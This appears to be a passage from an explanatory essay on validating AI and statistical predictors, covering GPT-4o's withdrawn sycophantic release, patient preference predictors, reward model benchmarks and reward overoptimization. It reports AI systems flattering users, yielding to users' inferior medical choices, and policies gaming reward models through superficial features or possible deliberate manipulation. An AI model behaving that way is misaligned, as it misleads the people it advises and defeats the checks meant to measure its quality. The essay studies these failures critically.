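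Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, the small group of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the standard tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured users' approval, through ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage, and OpenAI had already trained the model partly on users' approval. If people tend to approve of flattery, both the training signal and the test will favour a flattering model. Campbell and Fiske had warned psychologists that two measures can agree because they share a method. The testers used a different method: they judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended. Their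 doubts, though vague, were therefore better evidence than a second batch of ratings.

In its first statement on the withdrawal, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who gets support for a plan to quit her job may give a thumbs-up at once and learn only months later whether the plan was good. A thumbs-down is more useful because it usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and no single default personality could suit them all. The company has since said it will test for sycophancy and block a release on qualitative evidence even when the A/B test looks good.

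*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care (2026)* measured how often models give way to users, using 112 cases about the care of elderly people, a setting where some answers are clearly better than others. When a patient asking about her own care expressed no preference, the models had switched their recommendation by the fifth turn in 14.5% of cases, compared with 45.3% when she favoured an inferior option. The figures were nearly the same when the user asked on behalf of a parent, at 15.2% and 44.7%.

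A patient is entitled to choose the worse option, but that is no reason for an adviser to recommend it. A good doctor can respect a refusal of treatment and still say that the treatment would help. The experiment measured only the models' advice, so it doesn't show how many people would have followed that advice or how it would have affected them.

### Predicting an incapacitated patient's choice

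Some patients can neither choose nor approve of anything. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman with a severe brain injury after a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no advance directive (instructions for such a situation), and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

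Where people highly value individual choice, the usual standard is substituted judgment: surrogates, the relatives or others who decide for a patient, should choose what she would choose if she could. They often guess wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites the review as finding that surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time.

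Surrogates' accuracy varies widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes two studies, one with an average accuracy of 67% and the other 63%. In the second, accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% across situations. Surrogates in the first study were more accurate if they had already discussed the patient's preferences, and those in the second did better after listening to the patient talk about her values with a member of the research team. Conversation may therefore be an easy way to improve accuracy, at least for families who have it in time.

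In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical remedy called the patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and record characteristics such as age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would use the correlations between these characteristics and people's answers to estimate what a particular patient would want. Surrogates and doctors would normally consider the estimate alongside everything else they knew.

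In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues built a first version with machine learning, using data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, a second used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

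The comparison with partners is more informative than the comparison with 68%, because the partners answered the same question about the same people. But it covers only one treatment decision in one country, and even the best model was wrong about nearly three people in ten. The result supports giving a family the prediction as one more piece of information, though it gives little support for letting the prediction determine the decision.

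### Whether personal data improves the prediction

Earp and colleagues proposed a predictor that would use data about the individual patient rather than about people like her. They would fine-tune a language model on her emails, medical records, past treatment decisions and questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be. They expected it to be more accurate than a demographic predictor and to reflect her own reasons and values.

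Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not yet completed or tested a prototype when they replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They cite a study, apparently by Park and colleagues, in which a language model with interview data predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. But according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), Park and colleagues' models reached 86% of the rate at which people repeated their own earlier answers, so their accuracy was below 86%.

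The same paper describes a data set called Twin-2K-500, on which models averaged 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of people's consistency with themselves. This implies that people repeated their own answers only about 82% of the time. If people are roughly as consistent about medical preferences, no predictor could do much better than 82%, and a surrogate's 68% accuracy is closer to the achievable maximum than it seems.

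More personal data may not make models much more accurate either. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of Twin-2K-500, models were 76.5% accurate using demographics alone and 75.7% accurate using 500 of the person's own answers. The analysis was too small to rule out a gain in correlation, and it did not involve patients.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* questions whether fine-tuning a model on a patient's writing is the right task. The model can learn to write like her without learning which treatment she would choose. The paper accepts that the method could work if her writing contains relevant material, such as earlier remarks about treatment or religious belief. But then her family may only need someone to find the passage. In their reply, Earp and colleagues imagine a case much like this. Their model cites an old email in which a man wrote,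 after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want doctors to keep him alive in such a state.

No test can compare a prediction with what an incapacitated patient wants now. Earp and colleagues accept this and propose testing predictors against what competent people say about hypothetical situations. The target is therefore these answers, which are closest to approval when asked. A healthy person may be wrong about what she would want when ill, and even a perfect predictor of her answers would repeat that mistake.

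Medical records have a different weakness as a target because they can record a patient's choice without the reason for it. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes partly to historical mistrust and partly to cultural differences. A model trained on such orders might correctly predict that a patient would ask for resuscitation without showing whether she valued every chance of life or feared that doctors would give up on her too soon.

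Some surrogates reject the patient's predicted choice as a target. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. A more accurate forecast of the patient's choice would not address their objection.

### The objection to treating a person as a statistic

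Some philosophers think that even an extremely accurate predictor could give the wrong kind of reason for treating an individual in a certain way. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) begins with a legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car, and one company operates 99% of the blue buses in town. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to another company. The statistics seem to make it more likely than not that the first company is liable, which is all a civil court normally requires. Yet most American courts would not find against the company on that evidence.

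Sharadin then imagines a patient whose advance directive refuses palliative care. Her doctors give it to her anyway, because 99.94% of people with her demographic characteristics want it. Nobody proposes to use a predictor like this. But if people are sometimes wrong about their own preferences, following the predictor might be more likely to give her what she wants than following her directive. Even then, many readers will feel that she has a complaint.

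1. The predictor infers the patient's preference from the groups she belongs to.
2. Anyone who acts on this inference treats her preference as something that her group membership caused.
3. People form and revise preferences for reasons, and treating them as if they didn't violates their autonomy.
4. So acting on the prediction violates her autonomy.

Sharadin doubts the second premise. Suppose a dinner guest brings wine rather than beer because the host listens to public radio, and public radio listeners tend to prefer wine. The guest needn't believe that the radio station determines the host's taste, or that the host has no reasons for it. If the guest says only "I know you listen to public radio", the host may feel insulted, because the remark suggests that the guest has a low opinion of how she came to like wine. A fuller explanation removes the insult. On this view, using predictors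 seems disrespectful because of what people take it to imply.

One could defend the argument by claiming that any outside influence on a preference makes it less autonomous. Sharadin replies that almost no human choice would then count as autonomous. He leans towards rejecting the objection, but he officially concludes only that if bare statistics are a serious problem in court, they are one at the bedside too.

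A difference between courts and hospitals weakens this parallel. When the evidence against a bus company is inadequate, the court can leave Jane without compensation, which the law treats as the default. A hospital has no neutral option, because continuing to feed the 26-year-old woman and stopping are both decisions about her life. Someone who would refuse to convict on statistics could consistently use them here if nothing better were available. The imagined directive also makes the objection look stronger than it is for real predictors. They are about 70% accurate, so no doctor would have good grounds for using one to override a patient's clear instructions.

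With personal data, the first premise would no longer hold, because the inference wouldn't rest on group membership alone, but this might not satisfy every critic. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that a prediction, however personal its data, is a different kind of thing from a preference that the patient formed, thought about and authorised others to act on. That difference is a good reason to follow the patient's instructions where they exist, but it doesn't help us choose between a prediction and a relative's guess, since she authorised neither.

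### Statistical evidence and allocation in general

Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, extends the objection to loans, medical appointments and child welfare investigations. He begins with a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack and kill a guard. Few people would convict a prisoner merely because he was in the yard, although he is 99% likely to be guilty. Most would accept the word of an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time. Holm argues that an algorithm's score resembles the first kind of evidence. In slightly simplified form, his argument runs:

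1. If a decision-maker should give someone a resource because that person has some property, the property is what merits the resource.
2. The decision-maker must then be justified in believing that the person has it.
3. Purely statistical evidence does not justify such a belief.
4. An algorithm that supplies only statistical evidence therefore cannot meet this requirement.
5. So decision-makers should not allocate resources on an algorithm's purely statistical evidence alone.

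Holm supports the first premise with the example of a bank that lends to people with full-time jobs. If the bank loses its employment records and has to predict who has a job, having a job still merits the loan, not the probability of having one. This is true of the loan but not of every allocation. Screening for an eye disease is a way of finding out who has it, so a patient with a 20% chance of going blind without treatment may merit a specialist's appointment because of that chance, even if she turns out to be healthy.

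The second premise relies on an analogy with blame. How much we blame someone for a theft depends on how bad the theft was, not on how likely it is that she did it, so we must first settle whether she did it. Holm thinks an allocation likewise expresses a judgment that a person does or doesn't merit something. This is plausible when an agency calls a benefit claimant dishonest, but less so when a lender charges a higher rate to cover expected losses, because the lender can openly treat the decision as a bet.

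Holm supports the third premise with the example of a lottery. Someone with one ticket in a million can be almost certain that it will lose, but isn't justified in simply believing that it will. Philosophers disagree about why. On one account, good evidence is sensitive to the truth, meaning that it would probably be different if the claim were false. An eyewitness would probably not have accused an innocent prisoner, but the figure of 99 in 100 would be the same whichever prisoner was innocent. A critic can reply that a high enough probability does justify belief, but must then explain why the court should not convict everyone in the yard.

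The sensitivity account casts doubt on the fourth premise. In one of Holm's cases, an algorithm examines photographs of a patient's retinas for signs of disease. If the patient were healthy, the photographs would probably look different, so this evidence is much more like the eyewitness's testimony than the statistics in the prison yard case. A score that uses only age and postcode is closer to those statistics. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, also argue that some probabilities computed by software are not bare statistical evidence. The objection therefore applies to some algorithms much more than to others, depending on how their inputs relate to the person's case.

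Enoch and colleagues give the most practical reply by asking which of two legal systems a parent would choose for her children, one with philosophically better evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They expect her to choose the second. Holm answers that a legitimate procedure needs the right kind of evidence as well as accurate results. But he finds it hard to accept that a country short of eye specialists should give up automated screening, and he concludes that other benefits can outweigh the reason his argument gives against such systems.

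How much weight that reason deserves depends on whether anyone can get better evidence. A lender can ask an applicant about a missed payment, and a child welfare agency can visit the family. The 26-year-old woman's doctors cannot ask her anything, but her husband may remember what she said when a friend was in intensive care, and a search of her emails might find something similar.

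## How reward models are validated

Premise 2, that the accuracy holds on the cases the system will meet, should be easier to check for a reward model than for predictions about incapacitated patients, who cannot say whether the predictions were right. An AI company can always ask more people which of two answers they prefer. But it measures the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, the audit distribution, and then uses the model to score a policy's answers, which change as the policy learns.

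Reward models themselves also tend to get little scrutiny. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that people typically treat them as disposable intermediaries.

### How votes become scores

RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that developers collect preferences mainly for questions with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. One large source is Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a prompt and votes for one of two anonymous models' answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns 16,038 of these votes, cast by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models, into a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

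A program can do the labelling when there is a right answer. The other part of PPE has 2,555 prompts on subjects such as mathematics and coding, each with 32 answers that a program has marked right or wrong. Developers also use language models as annotators. One of the training sets in Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues' *RewardBench 2* (2025) contains about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled. A reward model trained on those pairs learns GPT-4o's preferences, which may differ from people's.

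The formula for predicting choices from scores comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If one answer scores d points higher than another, the formula predicts that people will prefer it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). If people prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, A's score must exceed B's by ln 3, or about 1.10. If they also prefer B to C 75% of the time, A's score exceeds C's by about 2.20, and the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 90% of the time. Real people may not be so consistent. If most prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

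In training, the developer adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty on each labelled pair. If r is an answer's score, the penalty is

ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

The penalty is about 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other answer and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

Ranking accuracy measures only whether the preferred answer scores highest, not by how much. A reward model that scored the three answers above at 100, 1 and 0 would have the same ranking accuracy as one that scored them at 2.20, 1.10 and 0, although its predicted probabilities would be unreasonable. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50% with two answers and 25% with four.

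### How high accuracy can go

If people disagree about which answer is better, no reward model can match all of their votes. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) discusses a large set of human judgments on whether a summary is supported by its source article, in which two raters agreed 73% of the time. The highest accuracy a model could reach on these judgments depends on how the disagreement is spread across the summaries, so it is not necessarily 73%.

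When two raters agree 73% of the time, the highest accuracy a model could achieve in predicting a rater's verdict can be anywhere from 73% to 84%, depending on how disagreement is spread across the summaries. Suppose that on every summary, 84% of people would give the same verdict. Two raters agree if both are in the majority or both in the minority, which happens 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of the time. A model that always predicted the majority verdict would be right 84% of the time. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 46% of the summaries and people split evenly on the rest. Two raters again agree 73% of the time, but no model could be right more often than that on average.

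The language models Gehrmann tested matched the human verdicts on 70% to 74% of summaries. Two of the strongest agreed with each other on 89%, so they probably shared many of their mistakes. A developer who used one to check the other would overestimate its accuracy.

On the Arena votes in PPE, the best entry in 2024 was right 68.6% of the time. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same votes, and all scored between 60% and 70%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.7%, lower than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 69.8%. Disagreement among voters is a likely reason stronger models do no better. But each comparison has only one vote, so nobody can calculate the highest achievable accuracy from these data.

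Some human labels may be mistakes. In *SEAL* (2024), a trained reward model disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs. It had also disagreed on most of these pairs before training, and a separate language model agreed with the human label on only 34% of that subset. Either many of those labels were wrong or the two models made the same errors.

Low accuracy can also mean that the reward model lacks information. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) took 2,830 questions from people whose needs were on record. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those needs and one that avoided them. Human raters found both answers accurate and relevant, but gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the person's needs and the second about 1.5. The best reward model chose correctly at most 75.9% of the time in any subject area. Supplying the list of needs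 raised accuracy to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The labels were clear, but the reward models mostly lacked information about what the person asking wanted. The best performer was Gemini 3 Flash itself, which may have had an advantage in judging its own writing.

### What comparisons leave open

Even if a reward model predicted every comparison correctly, its scores for different prompts would not be comparable, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. The highest-scoring answer to a prompt may also be bad, if all the others are worse.

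Comparisons also don't show whether people share a mild preference or disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of votes favour a short answer over a long one. Everyone may lean slightly towards short answers, or 60% of people may always want them and 40% never. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the short answer the same lead in both cases, about 0.41 points. A policy that maximizes the score will write short answers for everyone, which in the second case fails the same 40% of users every time.

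Reward models may serve some groups of people worse than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions that reward models score highly on controversial topics with the opinions of different demographic groups, and found that they matched poorly for several groups. Using prompts to steer the models toward a group's views was not enough to fix this.

### Four tests of whether accuracy predicts a better policy

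*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that training a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. But a developer choosing between two reward models still needs to know whether the more accurate one will produce the better policy.

The answer may depend on how the developer uses the scores. In best-of-N sampling, an unchanged language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the scores gradually change the language model itself.

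In a controlled experiment, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*) used one reward model as the "true" reward, since nobody can observe what people truly value. They trained ten reward models from the same starting model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten served in turn as the true reward for the other nine. They then optimized one policy against the true reward and another against the imperfect one, and compared how much true reward each policy gained. If the first gained four points and the second gained three, the imperfect reward model had delivered 75% of the possible gain.

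Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models tended to give better policies, but reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different policies, and the most accurate one often did not give the best policy. Results may be even less predictable with real reward models, because reversing labels at random mostly adds noise, whereas real annotators also make systematic errors, such as favouring long answers.

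Frick and colleagues tested reward models using votes from real people instead of a simulated truth. They chose nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench, then the standard test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the answer a reward model scored highest with one it scored lower. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable without scoring new ones during training. They put the nine trained copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes in six days.

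The best copy had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama, so it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine copies scored 1172 to 1176, slightly below the original but well within the margin of error. Good results on RewardBench therefore did not ensure a detectable improvement, and among these nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final ranking.

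Accuracy on the Arena votes in PPE was the best predictor of the final ranking, with a correlation of 0.77. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95 because there were only nine reward models, and Frick and colleagues had tried many measures before picking this one. The votes they used to measure accuracy also came from the same website as the votes they were trying to predict.

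RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, and in most of the test the reward model must pick one good answer from four. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original, partly because picking from four answers is harder than picking from two. A reward model that judges each pair correctly 90% of the time would pick the good answer from four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% on RewardBench 2, but 90.1% when Lai and colleagues presented the answers in pairs.

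Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The researchers also trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to about 60, so extra accuracy beyond a modest level brought little benefit.

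This held only if developers had built the reward model and the policy from the same trained model. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve a policy called Tulu 3, even when they had top scores, although Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same base version of Llama. Results also dropped when a reward model had learned from different prompts than the ones used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a top-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of downloading the reward model.

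Ma and colleagues report that Personalized RewardBench predicts results better than two earlier tests of personalization. They used six reward models to improve a very small policy, and a larger language model judged how well its answers met each person's needs. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for the earlier tests. But with six reward models, any rank correlation below about 0.89 could plausibly be due to chance. The least accurate of the six, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best policy. Without it, the correlation for PPO would have been 0.90.

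| Test of accuracy | Reward models | Use of the scores | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench prompts, simulated truth | 10 | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| RewardBench prompts, simulated truth | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| PPE, Arena votes | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-N | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | 17 | PPO | Results level off |
| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | Best-of-N | 0.26 |
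| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | PPO | 0.37 |

### Why the results differ

A reward model's performance is easier to predict in best-of-N than in PPO. In best-of-N, it only chooses among answers that the language model already writes, and a developer can put similar answers in the test. PPO moves the policy towards answers that were rare or absent at the start. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, accuracy was most informative for best-of-N when the test compared middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, it was most informative when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, because training had pushed the policy into that range. A test full of easy comparisons could miss the errors that matter most in training, which a policy may learn to exploit (reward overoptimization).

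Accuracy also predicts results better when the test resembles the eventual use. Under best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts, but accuracy on ordinary chat correlated at only 0.29. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics pairs fell to 0.15. The lineage mismatch that Malik and colleagues found may also have affected Personalized RewardBench, because its policy was a Qwen model and its six reward models came from the Llama and InternLM families.

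Part of the difference is statistical. The 113 reward models included some deliberately poor ones, and it is easy to predict that these will choose worse answers than good ones. The nine in the Arena experiment all scored near the top of RewardBench, where small differences may reflect little more than how hard developers had worked to do well on that test. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less about other developers' reward models than about the ones their own team had trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

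How well a reward model's score predicts training results also depends on the metric. Frick and colleagues checked whether each reward model, averaged over many votes, ranked the 20 chatbots in the right order. This had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy, but accuracy on individual pairs did correlate with it. A reward model can learn that one chatbot is usually better than another without being able to tell which of two answers from the same chatbot is better, and training depends on comparing such answers. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted results slightly better than its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. Accuracy also counts every error equally, although some errors do more damage in training than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that account for this difference.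 They usually predict results better, but sometimes still poorly.

### What reward models learn besides quality

A reward model can pick the right answer for a bad reason. Lai and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write out an explanation before naming the better answer. In one case, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but its explanation cites the sympathetic reply's bulleted list. If the reward model generally relies on bullet points to choose, a policy trained with it can get high scores by adding them to every reply.

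Two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three tests. When RRM-32B gave the right verdict, its explanation missed the proper reason in 37% to 62% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. Researchers then used each model to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B got better at its tasks, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

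Ranking accuracy clearly did not capture something important here, but it is less certain that bad reasons were the cause. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, Qwen3-8B, which may have helped. A model's written explanation also may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

Human votes reward style to some extent. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final Arena scores for style, accuracy on Arena votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on answers that a program could check predicted them as well as before. In Personalized RewardBench, simple classifiers that saw only features such as sentence length and the frequency of common words identified the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues regard this as too low to matter, but several reward models scored in the same range. Their stronger evidence is that rewording all the answers changed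 the reward models' accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

Reward models get some of their preferences from pretraining rather than from annotators. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, reward models built on Llama favour words to do with "agency", and those built on Google's Gemma favour words to do with "communion", even when developers train both on the same preference data. Checking the annotators' labels, however carefully, would not reveal the source of this difference.

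Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models for socially undesirable preferences, 16 of them dedicated reward models. One test gave a short context with two continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Twelve of the 16 reward models significantly preferred continuations that fitted gender stereotypes, and 12 significantly preferred those that fitted occupational stereotypes. None significantly preferred the continuations that contradicted either kind. Models with higher RewardBench scores were better at recognizing safe and ethical answers and avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but they were no better at avoiding gender stereotypes.

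An average can hide a reward model's biases. Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, scored the stereotype higher in about 51% of pairs overall, which looks neutral, but in 64% of the gender pairs and only 40% of the religion pairs. Another reward model, ArmoRM-8B, scored the gender stereotype higher 67% of the time in the same test, but showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in a second test of gender bias. Tests of the same bias in reward models can give conflicting results, as bias benchmarks for language models can.

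The wording of a test can affect the results as much as the choice of reward model does. On questions of everyday morality, one reward model's accuracy rose from 39% to nearly 100% when the prompt included a clear instruction. A similar change reversed another model's overall preference, from avoiding stereotypes to favoring them. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured these preferences in particular tests and did not train any policies, so their results don't show how far a chatbot trained with these reward models would share those preferences.

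### What a laboratory may claim

Suppose a laboratory's reward model agrees with 70% of new votes from its chatbot's users. The laboratory can claim that the model predicts which answers these users will choose when the answers are like the ones they compared. It should also have several people vote on some of the same pairs to estimate the highest accuracy that disagreement among voters allows, because 70% is excellent if that ceiling is 73% and mediocre if it is 95%. If the compared answers came from its current chatbot, the laboratory has fairly good grounds for using the reward model to choose among that chatbot's answers.

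The same accuracy figure supports much weaker claims about training. Malik and colleagues say good accuracy is a "prerequisite" for training with human feedback but is not sufficient. Even "prerequisite" may be slightly too strong, given how well the least accurate reward model did in the small experiment by Ma and colleagues. To claim that a reward model improves a policy, the laboratory has to train a policy with it and have people compare its answers with the original policy's, as Frick and colleagues did. This is expensive and tests only that policy and training method.

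The laboratory also has to keep measuring the reward model's accuracy, because as the policy changes, it writes answers that the original test didn't cover. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes an early system at Anthropic that retrained both the reward model and the policy about once a week on new feedback about deployed models, and people rated the resulting models substantially higher. Each new batch of votes can be used to test the old reward model before it is used for training. If the old reward model is much less accurate on the new batch than on the original test, the original figure no longer describes its accuracy on the answers it is scoring.

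## What happens when a policy is optimized against a reward model

Developers test a reward model on existing answers, then train a policy to find answers that score higher. Premise 3 is that the reward model remains accurate on the answers this search finds. The usual reason to doubt this is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Target" here means something people try to raise, not the recorded quantity a model predicts.) *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996, and the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart and to Donald Campbell, the psychologist who devised the tests of convergent and discriminant validity with Fiske.

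The law doesn't specify how much a measure can be optimized before it becomes unreliable. A test of ranking accuracy doesn't either, as a small example shows.

### One terrible answer in a thousand

Suppose a reward model ranks a language model's answers to a prompt perfectly, except that it gives the highest score to the one answer in 1,000 that is terrible. If the developer tests the reward model on random pairs of answers, only about 0.2% of the pairs include a terrible one, so accuracy is at least 99.8%.

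The developer then uses best-of-N sampling. The reward model picks a terrible answer whenever one is among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N, or about 10% for 100 samples and 63% for 1,000.

Suppose the quality of the other answers follows a bell curve. The table shows quality in standard deviations from the average, with a terrible answer at −5.

| Samples | Chance of picking a terrible answer | Average quality if none is terrible | Average quality overall |
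|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | about 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 2.25 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.24 | −1.97 |

Drawing more samples helps at first because it produces better ordinary answers, but beyond about 50 samples it does harm because it also produces terrible answers. The reward model and its accuracy are the same in every row.

### The rise and fall of true reward

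Gao and colleagues measured this kind of curve in real language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

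They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the original policy. To compute it, take each output the optimized policy produces, find how many times more probable that output has become, and average the logarithms. For best-of-N sampling this comes to ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 for 100 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed

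d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α controls the early gains and β the later losses. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, and disappear at 25, or roughly 200 billion samples. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

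Reward models held up better under optimization when they were larger or had more training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as for smaller policies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model.

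Noise in the scores can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and unrelated noise, both following bell curves, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality. An answer that scores 5 points above average is then expected to be only 4 points better than average, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps giving them higher scores even after the extra length stops helping.

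Gao et al. also describe two other ways Goodhart's law can operate. A policy may produce more of a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, or it may deliberately manipulate the reward model. They thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do the latter and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could. The curves also don't measure any difference between the gold model's scores and real people's judgments, so they probably understate the problem.

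Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove in a simplified model that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)).

Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimization has no information left to use. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons (M) for training much smaller reward models. The peak reward followed √(ln M) closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest model), though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990). Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 makes √(ln M) only 1.4 times as large. The room for optimization therefore grows very slowly with the amount of preference data, at least under best-of-N sampling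 and the idealized form of reinforcement learning tested.

### Low error and high regret

Developers cannot in general rely on reducing a reward model's expected error to prevent the decline. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Fluri and colleagues (2025) showing that a limit on this error does not in general guarantee low regret. Regret is the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy.

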